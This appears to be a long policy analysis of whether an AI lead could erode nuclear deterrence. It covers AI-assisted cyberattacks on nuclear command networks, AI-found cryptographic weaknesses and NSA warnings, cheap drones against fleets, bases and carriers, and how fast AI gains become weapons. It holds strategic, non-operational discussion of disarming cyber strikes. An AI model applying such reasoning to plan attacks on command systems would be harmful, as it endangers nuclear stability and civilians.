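An attacker could try to break into a rival's nuclear command and control to stop launch orders from reaching the missiles, which would leave its own missile defences with nothing to intercept. It could also read the rival's secret messages to learn where the rival's forces are going. Both are mostly problems of software and mathematics, where AI has advanced fastest, and neither needs a fleet of satellites that the rival would notice.

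### What a command network has to do

Nuclear command and control has to warn leaders of an attack, let them decide, and transmit their order. In the United States, infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch and ground radars then track the missiles, so operators can check one kind of sensor against another. The president confers with advisers and, as far as the public knows, has sole authority to order a launch. Crews in silos, bombers and submarines then have to receive the order and confirm that it is genuine.

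The network must never pass on a false order and must always deliver a real one, even after bombs have wrecked much of it. Its designers therefore duplicate almost everything. American submarines, for example, can receive very-low-frequency radio, which reaches a little way into seawater, and aircraft can transmit it if the ground stations are destroyed.

Some of the equipment is old, partly because replacing a system that can never be switched off is risky. Until 2019, one American system for sending nuclear orders stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Old equipment is somewhat harder to attack because it is simpler, with less code and few links to other networks. But attackers can still reach an isolated network through the software and spare parts that people carry into it. The Stuxnet program, discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges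 at an Iranian uranium plant whose control network had no internet connection.

Backup communication links work best when they differ from one another. If every link uses the same chip or encryption device, one flaw could disable them all. A mix of 1970s radios and modern satellites is awkward to maintain, but the two are unlikely to share a flaw.

Modernisation could reduce that variety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the record of a meeting of more than 60 specialists, notes proposals to use commercial systems in the next American network. It also lists possible uses of AI in the network, from routing messages to advising the president. Newer systems are easier to repair but have more code and more connections.

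### The splendid first cyber strike

Mitre imagines an AI company announcing a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. His "splendid first cyber strike" would use such a model to find and exploit weaknesses throughout an enemy's defences. To prevent the enemy from retaliating with its own cyberattack, the attacker would have to disable the enemy's hacking units and cut off any access they already had to the attacker's networks. Those units need little more than computers and a connection, so they could soon start again from another building or country.

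To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker that disables a rival's command network also has to destroy the nuclear weapons before the rival restores contact with them. The difficulty depends on how long the network has to stay down.

| Weapons | How long the outage must last | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | 10 to 30 minutes | The attacker knows where they are and only has to wait for its own missiles to land |
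| Launchers on the road | Hours to weeks | The United States and Israel hunted Iran's launchers for weeks and did not destroy them all |
| Submarines at sea | Months | In Stefanick's calculation, ten attack submarines have only a 10% chance of finding five missile submarines in 60 days |

A cyberattack would therefore help most against silos, where a short delay could stop the rival from launching on warning. The attacker would still have to find the rival's submarines. A navy that feared losing contact with its submarines for a long time could also give their captains instructions in advance, as Britain does.

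The attacker would also struggle to tell whether the attack had worked. The rival's forces might stay silent because they had lost contact with their leaders, or because they were receiving orders normally and waiting.

### What AI can find in software

Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can find and exploit flaws by itself in a very wide range of software, according to the company's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. The Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute, a British research group, thinks the main change is in cost. It argues in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it have become cheaper and faster, and depend less on scarce experts.

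AI's ability to find software flaws matters for military networks because expert time has limited how many targets even a rich state could study. But most of the public evidence for this ability comes from commercial software, which anyone can copy and examine. An attacker would usually have to steal or infer the code of a nuclear command network before AI could search it for flaws. That secrecy gives less protection as a military buys more commercial components.

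In the same work, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages that had survived two years of expert review. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. The model also improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. Neither result affected a system in use.

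### The lattice results of November 2026

Most secure communication begins with public-key cryptography, which lets two parties agree on a secret key without meeting first and lets a recipient check who signed a message. The older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, rely on problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Governments are therefore moving to "post-quantum" methods that should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Two of the main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

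On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model. One gives a quantum method for solving some lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, so the work grows far more slowly with problem size than experts had expected. Such a method can still be slower than older attacks at the sizes people use. For example, if an old attack takes 2^n steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)^4), then at n = 256 the old attack takes 2^256 steps and the new one takes 2^4096. The two are equal at n = 65,536, and above that the new attack is faster.

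The real formulas are more complicated, but the result is similar. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, judged that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be nowhere near enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The stronger versions also keep n at 256 and use more blocks of that size, so they come no closer to the sizes at which the new method gives an advantage. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more".

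The US standards agency, NIST, confirmed on 3 December that its post-quantum standards remain in place. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will also retire older, quantum-vulnerable methods sooner than planned, though the agency gave no new dates.

The result is still a warning for military planners. The panel expects others to improve the attack soon. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the work lowered its long-term confidence in "structured" lattices, which both standards use. The largest versions of the same two standards are among the methods approved for American national security systems, which Stern (2026) lists in slides for the National Cryptologic Foundation. A much better attack on structured lattices could therefore threaten key agreement and most signatures together.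 The panel recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, which is the same principle as duplicating radio links. The approved list already does this in part, because its separate signature methods for software updates do not use lattices.

### The discovery nobody has published

Two days after Anthropic's papers appeared, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, told operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in encryption in current use. In CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology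 chief of Britain's cyber agency, confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about current algorithms but gave no details.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if the discoveries make an attack easier but still impractical, or if they affect only some systems.

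Outsiders disagree about which systems those are. Several cryptographers suspect an elliptic curve called P-256, and CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that two browser makers have begun to abandon it. A little more than half the web certificates issued in November relied on it. Gongora's *Digital security* quotes a much broader answer from Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare and says AI companies briefed him: "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography." If the cryptographers are right, newer American military equipment may be less exposed than the web, because the NSA stopped recommending P-256 in 2015.

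The NSA's advice is also the closest thing to a public official assessment of what AI means for military systems. It covers national security systems, which include military command and control and weapons equipment, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. But it deals with encryption and does not assess how well those systems would withstand an AI search for software flaws.

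### What a state would lose

Secrecy is a strategic asset because hidden forces depend on it. A rival that could read a military's messages might learn, without better sonar or more satellites, where submarines would patrol, when missile launchers would leave their garrisons and which launchers were decoys. It might also learn how far the government was prepared to go in a crisis, which matters a great deal when each side is trying to make the other back down.

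Reading a rival's messages for years is a serious advantage, but it is far from enough for a disarming strike. From the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985, John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold cipher keys to the Soviet Union, which used them to read many US Navy messages. The Soviet navy learned much about how the Americans were tracking its submarines, but it never became able to destroy the American missile submarines at sea.

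Some protection would survive even if public-key encryption were broken. A military can deliver secret keys by courier and encrypt its messages with a cipher such as AES, which does not depend on RSA or elliptic curves. A submarine that only listens sends nothing for a rival to intercept. Militaries keep secret how far their nuclear command links rely on public-key methods, so outsiders cannot say how much a break would expose.

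Traffic that a rival has already recorded is harder to protect, because no later upgrade can change the encryption on it. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023) warned that attackers might steal sensitive data and wait for a quantum computer to read it, and the agency now says attackers are already collecting it. The damage depends on how long the secret matters. A submarine's position is worthless within days, but the design of a submarine that will serve for 30 years from 2026 stays valuable until about 2056. If a navy sent that design with old encryption in 2026, breaking the encryption at any time before 2056 would expose it, even if the navy upgraded its links in 2031.

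A state that broke a rival's codes would have strong reason to hide it. Codebreaking is therefore the clearest example of what worries Winter-Levy most, an advance that rivals do not notice and so do not counter. In this case the AI companies told the US government, which warned everyone, but a government that preferred to read its rivals' messages could have kept quiet.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

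The same AI can help attackers or defenders find software flaws. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, companies including Microsoft, Google and Cisco use the Mythos model to look for weaknesses in their own products, with up to $100 million in free use. Mozilla has already fixed several serious flaws that Anthropic's models found in the Firefox browser.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thinks the first side to use AI well gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he says that side could secure its own systems before others attacked them, and plant hidden access in a rival's systems as a deterrent. He doubts the Pentagon will move fast enough, because the army, navy and air force each argue for their own kind of warfare and cyber has no service of its own to argue for it.

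Fixing flaws may be harder for defenders than finding them. Suppose a network has 100 flaws and an attacker has found 80 of them. If the defender independently finds 95 and fixes them all, five remain, and the attacker knows of about four. If the defender finds the same 95 but has fixed only 40% of them when war begins, 62 remain, and the attacker knows of about 50. This defender would gain little from better AI until it could install the fixes.

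Military equipment is hard to move to new encryption. The NSA warns that the encryption built into firmware and hardware "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime", as quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). Some equipment will need replacing, and until then the agency wants operators to isolate and monitor what they cannot fix. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US federal agencies must change how their most important systems agree keys by the end of 2030 and how those systems sign messages by the end of 2031, and the rest should follow by 2035. A country that gained an AI lead in 2028 would have it while agencies were still making these changes.

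The 2026 results do not contradict RAND's expectation that AI will favour cyber defenders in the long term. Until then, the danger is greatest for states with old equipment, few engineers and no access to the best models.

### Why a commander might not trust a cyber weapon

Unlike a stored missile, a cyber weapon can stop working because the rival's network has changed. A routine upgrade can close a hidden point of access, and checking whether it is still open risks revealing it. Suppose each point of access independently has a 2% chance of being lost every month. After a year, any one of them has a 78% chance of still working, but the chance that ten all still work is about 9%.

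Using a cyberweapon also exposes the flaws it relies on, which can then be fixed. After researchers found Stuxnet, they published how it worked, and software companies fixed the flaws it used. An attacker that tested some of its cyberweapons in a small conflict would therefore lose them for a large one. It also couldn't threaten a rival convincingly, because proving that it could disable the rival's network would show the rival what to repair.

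A country with a large lead in AI could ease some of these problems. It could replace lost access quickly, keep several ways into each system, and build better replicas to practise on. But it would still have to infer how the most isolated parts of the network worked, and it would be risking its own cities if it was wrong. A cyberattack is more useful as an addition to a plan that might succeed without it, for instance by confusing the warning system for a few minutes, than as a step the plan depends on.

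### The danger of doubting one's own network

A government can start worrying without proof that a rival has entered its command network. If it finds an intruder in its warning system, it cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to prepare an attack. If it finds nothing, a rival with better AI may still be hidden there.

In the last week of November 2026, rumours that AI companies had broken modern encryption spread for days before Anthropic published results with no practical effect. On 4 December an OpenAI executive had to deny another false report of a breakthrough. Unlike the public, a president who heard such a rumour during a crisis might not feel able to wait for the facts.

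As Horowitz described, leaders who doubt that their orders will get through can be tempted to launch on warning or to automate retaliation, which the Soviet Union partly did. Goldstein and Salib suggest the United States might also let more people order a launch if it feared that AI-guided drones could kill the president. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists meeting pointed out that delay can be useful, because slow human channels give both sides time to calm down.

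One safer response is for a state to add simple, separate radio links to its forces. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) also proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic limits that would stop AI in command systems from taking steps towards nuclear use. Each state would benefit from its own firebreaks even if its rivals refused to adopt them, provided the firebreaks did not also block a genuine order.

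### Testing the claims

A government could learn most from attacking a full copy of its own network. It would give an independent team the best available AI, but only the information a foreign intelligence service could plausibly steal. The team would attack the copy while commanders tried to send an order, and the government would record the share of crews that received a valid order in time. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether repairs were keeping up with advances in AI. Good results would justify more confidence in the government's own deterrent. The government would learn much less about whether it could disable a rival's network, because it cannot copy that network as accurately.

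The questions about encryption should be easier to answer. Publishing the secret discovery would show which systems it affects and how much computing power an attack requires. For lattices, cryptographers can watch whether new attacks need less computing power at the key sizes people use, rather than only at enormous ones. If the NSA dropped ML-KEM or ML-DSA from its approved list, or militaries went back to sending most of their keys by courier, they would probably know of a working attack.

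## Whether cheap autonomous weapons make ships, tanks, bombers and bases obsolete

An asset can also lose its value if a rival can destroy it with something far cheaper. Recent wars provide more evidence about this than about missile defence or codebreaking. Ukraine, with almost no navy, drove a Russian fleet out of its main port, and in 2026 Iran hit American bases across the Middle East. But people steered most of the Ukrainian weapons, and Iran aimed mainly at buildings that could not move. These wars are therefore better evidence about cheap weapons than about autonomous ones, which can steer themselves or pick out a target without a person.

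A weapon is obsolete when something else can do its job for less, or when it can no longer do the job at all. Being easy to destroy does not make it obsolete. Foot soldiers are very easy to kill, yet armies keep them because nothing else can hold ground.

### The Black Sea Fleet

Ukraine's best-known success at sea came in April 2022, when, according to its Ministry of Defence, it sank the cruiser *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with Neptune anti-ship missiles. It then turned to sea drones, which are small uncrewed boats packed with explosives. At least seven attacked Sevastopol, the fleet's base in occupied Crimea, that October and damaged the new flagship, according to SlashGear's *Ukraine Keeps Sinking Russian Ships In The Black Sea*. Within a year most of the fleet had left for Novorossiysk, on the eastern side of the Black Sea.

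Ukrainian and independent counts of the losses agree fairly well. Klymenko's *How Ukraine Destroyed the Russian Black Sea Fleet* lists 22 ships and boats destroyed and 20 damaged. Oryx, which checks losses against photographs, counts at least 21 vessels destroyed, nine of them warships. The Snake Island Institute puts the damage at just over a fifth of the fleet.

The surviving ships stopped doing much of their job. Russia cut its patrols and stopped sending supplies to Syria through the Black Sea, according to *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI believes that failed attacks and the mere threat of attack contributed to this.

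In 2023 a British defence minister called the Russian fleet's withdrawal a "functional defeat". RUSI's Sidharth Kaushal was more cautious in Business Insider's *Russia has 'clearly lost its control' over the Black Sea*, because the fleet had moved to Novorossiysk the previous winter and then returned. This time the move has lasted, and Euromaidan Press (2026) reported in April that the fleet was largely limited to launching missiles from a small area near Novorossiysk. Even that port is no longer safe, since Ukrainian aerial drones attacked at least eight warships there in March. But Ukraine has not gained control of the sea, and the fleet can still fire at Ukrainian cities.

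Nobody has shown that AI played more than a minor part in this campaign. Operators steered the boats by video over satellite links, and engineers used their feedback to improve the design within months. Geography also helped Ukraine, because the Black Sea is small enough for its drones to cross and Turkey, which controls the only entrance, has barred Russia from bringing in replacement warships. A fleet in the Pacific could stay much farther from an enemy's coast.

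### Operation Spider's Web

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web launched 117 small drones from trucks against four Russian air bases. CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the cost of each drone at $600 to $1,000, so all 117 cost at most $117,000. Ukraine said they had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft and caused up to $7 billion in damage, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025).

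Independent counts are lower. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reports that satellite images confirmed 15 aircraft destroyed and that drone footage showed up to 23. American officials quoted by Air Data News estimated that about ten were destroyed and up to 20 hit. Even on the lowest count, Ukraine used about 12 drones, costing less than $12,000 in total, for each aircraft destroyed. One of the types it attacked, the A-50 radar plane, costs around $350 million. With more than 18 months of planning and smuggling included, the attack would still have cost far less than the aircraft it destroyed.

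AI probably helped with the last few seconds of each attack. Pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, while ArduPilot, a free autopilot program, kept them steady whenever the signal lagged. CSIS thinks that image-recognition software, trained on old Soviet aircraft in a Ukrainian museum, may have helped pilots hit weak points such as fuel tanks. Nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone attacked autonomously. CSIS gives more credit to organisation, reconnaissance and logistics than to AI.

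The raid exposed a weakness in how Russia parked its bombers. The drones could not have reached Siberia without trucks, and they could not have caught a bomber in flight. Hangars and jamming of the mobile networks around each base would have stopped many of them. Such raids still endanger nuclear forces, because the sensors that would warn bomber crews to take off are not meant to detect trucks outside the fence. Horowitz says in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* that almost any state or militant group could carry out similar strikes.

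### Tanks in Ukraine

Ukraine now uses about 9,000 drones a day, according to the Hoover Institution, and a ChinaTalk discussion attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones. The casualty figure does not show what share of destroyed tanks were lost to drones. That share is hard to measure because drones often destroy tanks that mines or shells have already stopped.

Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of land warfare, argues in *Back In the Trenches* (2023) that heavy tank losses are nothing new, and compares Ukraine with the Second World War. His upper figure for Russian tank losses relies on Ukrainian claims, and his lower one on Oryx's photographs.

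| Army | Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it started with |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 80% |
| Germany | 1944 | 122% |
| Russia | First 350 days of the invasion | 50–96% |
| Ukraine | First 350 days of the invasion | At least 51% |

A loss rate above 100% was possible because factories kept supplying new tanks. Nobody concluded from the losses of 1944 that tanks were obsolete. Biddle thinks armies limit the effect of new weapons by adapting, and that changes in behaviour, such as spreading out and hiding, matter most.

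His comparison has a serious gap, though, because it covers only the first 350 days of the war. That period ended in February 2023, when both armies used far fewer small attack drones than they do now. The table therefore shows that an army can lose most of its tanks and still want more, but it provides little evidence of what drones have done since.

Both armies have adapted by using jammers, nets and metal cages, and by keeping vehicles hidden and spread out. The National Interest's *Drones Have Not Yet Killed Armored Warfare* (2024) sensibly proposes judging such measures by whether they can limit drones to destroying single vehicles instead of whole platoons. But if tanks can survive only by staying spread out, they can no longer mass for a breakthrough, which was one of their main uses.

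Neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian army has managed a large armoured advance since mid-2023. Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, attributes this in *Foreign Affairs* to conditions particular to this war, in which both armies lost their best units early, neither controls the air, and few troops hold a front of more than 600 miles. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, similarly suspect that drones look dominant because the armies facing them manoeuvre badly.

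The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disagrees and calls the changes in Ukraine a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how wars work. It points out that Iranian drones have also troubled American and Gulf forces, which fight very differently from Ukraine's. This weakens the argument that Ukraine is a special case, at least for the defence of bases.

### American bases in the Middle East

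Using satellite images, The Washington Post found that 228 structures or pieces of equipment had been damaged or destroyed at 15 US military sites by mid-April (*Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported*, Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Wall Street Journal later counted 274 structures at 24 installations, and the Pentagon puts the damage at $5 billion to $15 billion (*Iran war damage to US bases may cost billions in reconstruction*, News, 2026). That is on top of the $48.3 billion the war had cost by 13 November (*Iran war costs surpass $48 bil. as lawmakers demand unreleased estimates*, The Korea Times, 2026).

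Iran chose targets that other American forces depended on. Scanlon (2026) describes strikes on radars, satellite terminals, refuelling aircraft and an E-3, which serves as a flying radar and command post. American crews had repeatedly parked the E-3 in the same unprotected spot.

*U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists 81 aircraft lost or damaged by early October, including in accidents and friendly fire. Iranian strikes on bases account for only 15 of these, eight of them lightly damaged, which means far fewer aircraft were lost on the ground than headlines suggest. Of the 81, 49 were uncrewed, most of them Reaper drones that cost around $30 million each, so removing the pilot does not by itself make an aircraft cheap or hard to shoot down.

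The bases lost much of their usefulness, but the campaign continued. The Navy moved its regional headquarters from Bahrain to Florida. Supplies had to come from hubs as far away as Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, on cycles of 14 to 18 days, according to Newsday's *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026). Yet Park concludes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that the attacks did not diminish American operations. Moving forces farther back would protect them much less against an enemy with longer-range missiles, such as China.

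Iran did not need AI to aim so precisely, because hangars don't move. Russia supplied intelligence on US forces, and American officials say Chinese entities provided detailed images of a base in Jordan before a deadly strike in July. AI contributed more on the American side, by speeding up the search for launch sites. But CNA's *Iran is ending the dream of remote-controlled war* points out that Iran's Shahed attack drones can take off from the back of a pickup truck, and that Iran has too many trucks to watch.

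### Running out of interceptors

The United States began the war with almost 2,800 Patriot and THAAD interceptors, its main land-based defences against ballistic missiles. By the end of July it had about 1,100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is running low on advanced defensive missiles* (2026). Factories were making only about 620 Patriots and 96 THAADs a year.

One attack in September shows how fast the stock of interceptors can fall. Outlook India's *Iran Missile Attack* reports that Iran fired around 20 ballistic missiles at Jordan and US forces answered with 60 to 70 Patriots and more than a dozen THAADs. Small Wars Journal (2026) puts the newest Patriot's price at $3.9 million. At that price, the Patriots alone cost about $12 million to $14 million for each incoming missile. If every incoming missile took as many Patriots, a year's production of 620 would stop only about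 190 missiles. One official called the September figure roughly a normal week's use, so the average attack takes fewer interceptors.

Ballistic missiles, which are not especially cheap, caused much of this drain. The cost ratio is worse against drones. Assuming a Shahed costs $50,000, one Patriot interceptor costs as much as 78 of them. Commanders can save Patriots by shooting drones down with guns or cheaper interceptors, or by letting a weapon hit an empty building. Concrete shelters, which are not used up the way interceptors are, would also help.

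CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to recover. Iran has therefore weakened the United States in Asia without winning the war at home. This weakening may matter more to the balance of power than the damage to the bases.

### What autonomy adds

Jamming has been one of the main defences against small drones, because most of them need a radio link to a pilot. Suppose jammers cut the link to 70 of 100 drones before they strike, so that at most 30 can hit their targets. If AI software on board can finish the attack for 60% of those 70, another 42 can hit, for a total of 72. Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Both armies in Ukraine fly some that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect, though the cable limits their range.

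Autonomy also lets one person control more weapons. A pilot who has to steer by video can attack with only one drone at a time. If each pilot could supervise ten, 100 pilots could send 1,000 drones at once, enough to overwhelm defences that could stop 100. The number of drones available would then matter more than the number of trained pilots.

Software that recognises targets can correct a weapon's aim near the end of its flight. This is most useful against things that move, such as ships and tanks, and adds almost nothing against fixed targets such as fuel depots. An enemy can fool the software with decoys, and an operator who has lost contact with the weapon cannot correct a mistake.

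### Aircraft carriers in the Pacific

The United States has 11 aircraft carriers, each with about 5,000 people aboard. Their main test would be a war over Taiwan. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023) reports the results of a wargame of a Chinese invasion, played 24 times. In most games, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion. Before the project ended, its staff told Breaking Defense (2022) that the United States usually lost two carriers, 20 surface ships and around 500 aircraft per game.

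These wargame results suggest that carriers were already in danger from ordinary missiles, even without swarms of autonomous weapons. The results depend on the designers' assumptions and are not a forecast.

Distance is the carrier's main problem. According to 19FortyFive, the longest-ranged fighter on American carriers can strike targets 600 to 670 nautical miles away (about 1,110 to 1,240 km). Asia Times discusses Chinese missile attacks on a carrier 3,000 km away. A carrier that stayed beyond that range would be about 1,760 km too far away for its fighters to reach the Chinese coast without refuelling. New tanker drones will extend the fighters' range, but not nearly enough to close that gap.

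Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Floating Liabilities* says that even Iran used its missiles to keep two American carriers about 1,100 km away, which left the carriers' fighters little range to spare for targets inland.

To hit a moving carrier, China has to find it, track it and guide missiles to it. As with a mobile launcher, the area the carrier could be in grows with the time between the last sighting and the missile's arrival. A carrier at 30 knots covers 10 nautical miles in 20 minutes. The AI tracking that Bracken describes would have to work while American forces attacked China's satellites and drones and laid false trails.

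AI might help more once the missiles arrive. The American naval officer Wayne Hughes devised a simple model of missile combat, and *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) uses it to explain the value of numbers. In a basic version, the hits on a ship equal the missiles that home in on it minus those its defenders can stop. Suppose China fires 80 missiles at a carrier whose escorts can stop 40. If half go for decoys or empty sea, the escorts stop the other 40 and the carrier survives. If better recognition software raises the share on target to 80%, 64 missiles home in and 24 hit. The defenders could cancel that gain with better decoys or more interceptors, and AI would help them with both.

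Small drones still cannot replace an aircraft carrier. The drones that burned Russian bombers flew a short distance with a small charge. A weapon that can cross 1,000 km of ocean and cripple a large warship needs an engine, fuel and a heavy warhead, which make it a cruise missile and as expensive as one. A drone also cannot base fighters off a distant coast for months. China is building its own carriers, which 19FortyFive (2026) interprets as a sign that Beijing does not consider them obsolete. But Beijing may want them mainly for use against weaker neighbours.

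In a war over Taiwan, carriers would probably have to stay out of range of China's missiles until China had used up many of them or lost the means to aim them. Carriers would keep their value almost everywhere else.

### Who gains

So far, cheap weapons have mostly helped weaker states keep stronger ones away. Ukraine confined Russia's Black Sea Fleet but has not retaken Crimea, and Iran drove forces out of bases but did not stop the bombing. In a war over Taiwan, China can use missiles and drones to hold off American carriers, and Taiwan can use them against invasion ships. If both succeed, neither side controls the sea, which favours Taiwan as long as it can hold out without new supplies.

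A long war favors the side that can make the most weapons, which is probably China. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, nearly all of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war. By 2025 the share had fallen to about 38%, so a country under enough pressure can reduce its dependence within a few years. The United States would have to reduce its own dependence while rebuilding its stock of interceptors.

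A lead in AI has mattered much less than factories, satellites and good planning. It would matter more if software could reliably beat jamming and decoys, because the leader could get more hits from the same number of weapons. But the leader would still need the weapons, and a rival that produced ten times as many could make up for a much lower hit rate.

Trials could directly measure the effect of autonomous guidance. An army could fly the same drones with and without it against moving vehicles, while an independent team jammed the drones and set out decoys the programmers had not seen. For tanks, the most useful evidence would be battlefield records of what first stopped each tank and what finally destroyed it.

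Carriers need a more demanding test. A team with satellites, drones and the best available AI would try to track a real carrier group for several weeks, accurately enough to aim a missile at any moment, while the group's captain did everything possible to escape. In a second trial, testers could fire a large salvo at a remotely controlled ship protected by real escorts. Outsiders could watch shipbuilding budgets instead. If China stopped building carriers, or the United States replaced its own with submarines and long-range missiles, that country's planners would probably have concluded that carriers could no longer perform their missions.

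## How quickly an AI lead could become usable military power

Some analysts expect AI to give a decisive advantage, some trust nuclear deterrence to hold, and others expect gradual change. Much of their disagreement is about time. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might be decisive. Pimpale allows two to five years for construction, while the adoption theorists expect decades. To give a military advantage, a discovery made on a computer has to become a working weapon, in large enough numbers and with trained crews, before the other side catches up or finds a countermeasure.

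### From discovery to fielded force

The last column of this table describes an imaginary ten-year weapons programme.

| Step | What AI had sped up by late 2026 | What still takes time | Years in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Mathematics, software and codebreaking | Experiments that need equipment or sea time | 2 |
| Design | Writing code; other engineering is at an earlier stage | Settling what the weapon has to do | 2 |
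| Testing | Computer analysis of the results | Flights, sea trials and repairs after failures | 2 |
| Production | Little that anyone has made public | Factories, suppliers and skilled workers | 3 |
| Training | Little that anyone has made public | Practice with the real weapon | 0.5 |
| Deployment | Planning and choosing targets, as in Iran | Moving the weapon into place | 0.5 |

If AI made the programme's four years of research and design ten times faster and changed nothing else, the programme would still take 6.4 years. Finishing in two years would also require cutting the other six years of work to 1.6, an almost fourfold speedup in the steps where AI has so far helped least.

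The earliest military use of an AI lead is likely to be finding targets for existing weapons. Software that searches satellite images can be produced without a factory, and it could guide missiles that a country already owns. If research and design for this software took four years, and testing and installation took six months, AI that made research and design ten times faster would cut the total from 4.5 years to 0.9.

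AI can produce results suddenly in fields like mathematics, where nobody has to build anything. OpenAI gave its models open problems for more than a year, but the groundbreaking results began only after it switched to a better model, according to its paper *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of problems at once.

Naval hardware takes far longer to develop. According to O'Connor, the US Government Accountability Office found in July that the Navy's Orca, a very large underwater drone, was about five years late. Manta Ray, another American underwater drone, should be ready for operations in about a decade. The Navy is asking companies how "Super Intelligence" could help design its next attack submarine, but it still expects to start buying the submarines in 2040, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs "Super Intelligence" role in designing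 a quieter SSN(X)*. Building the first one would take several more years.

These examples are weaker evidence against a fast path than they seem. Much of Orca's delay came before AI could do useful engineering, and the submarine's date depends on budgets and shipyards as well as design. Governments can also run steps in parallel or skip some in wartime, as Ukraine did when its engineers improved their sea drones within months. But Ukraine could tolerate losing some of these small boats while it learned, whereas a state planning a disarming nuclear strike can't learn from failures in the same way.

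### What a tenfold fall in cost would take

Pimpale bases the forecast of a tenfold fall in hardware costs partly on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. The companies spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development, 21 to 22% on overheads such as finance, legal work and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51% on the direct costs of production and launches.

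If AI did all research, development and overhead work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and just over three. A tenfold fall would also require production to become three to five times cheaper.

Pimpale answers that production costs also include a lot of engineering, such as the pay of quality and test engineers and the price of components like the star tracker, which costs far more than its parts. This is a good reason to expect more than a threefold fall. But a tenfold fall would leave only 10% of the original spending, so materials, energy, machinery and manual work would have to make up no more than a fifth to a third of today's production costs. The companies' accounts do not separate these from office work, so they cannot be used to check whether the share is that low.

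Some research spending also goes to physical items such as propellant, test facilities and hardware. If these make up a quarter of research spending at the company that spends 48% on research and development, they come to 12% of the original total. The total then could not fall tenfold unless these items became cheaper too.

The star tracker is expensive partly because its makers sell so few that each sale has to cover a large share of the design and testing costs. A country that ordered tens of thousands would spread those costs with or without AI. A large rival could do the same, so that part of the saving would not give the leader in AI an advantage.

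Heavy use of AI labour is also expensive for now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calculates that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. That is twice the $1,200 an engineer paid $150 an hour costs for an eight-hour day, though the AI may do far more work than the engineer and will probably get cheaper.

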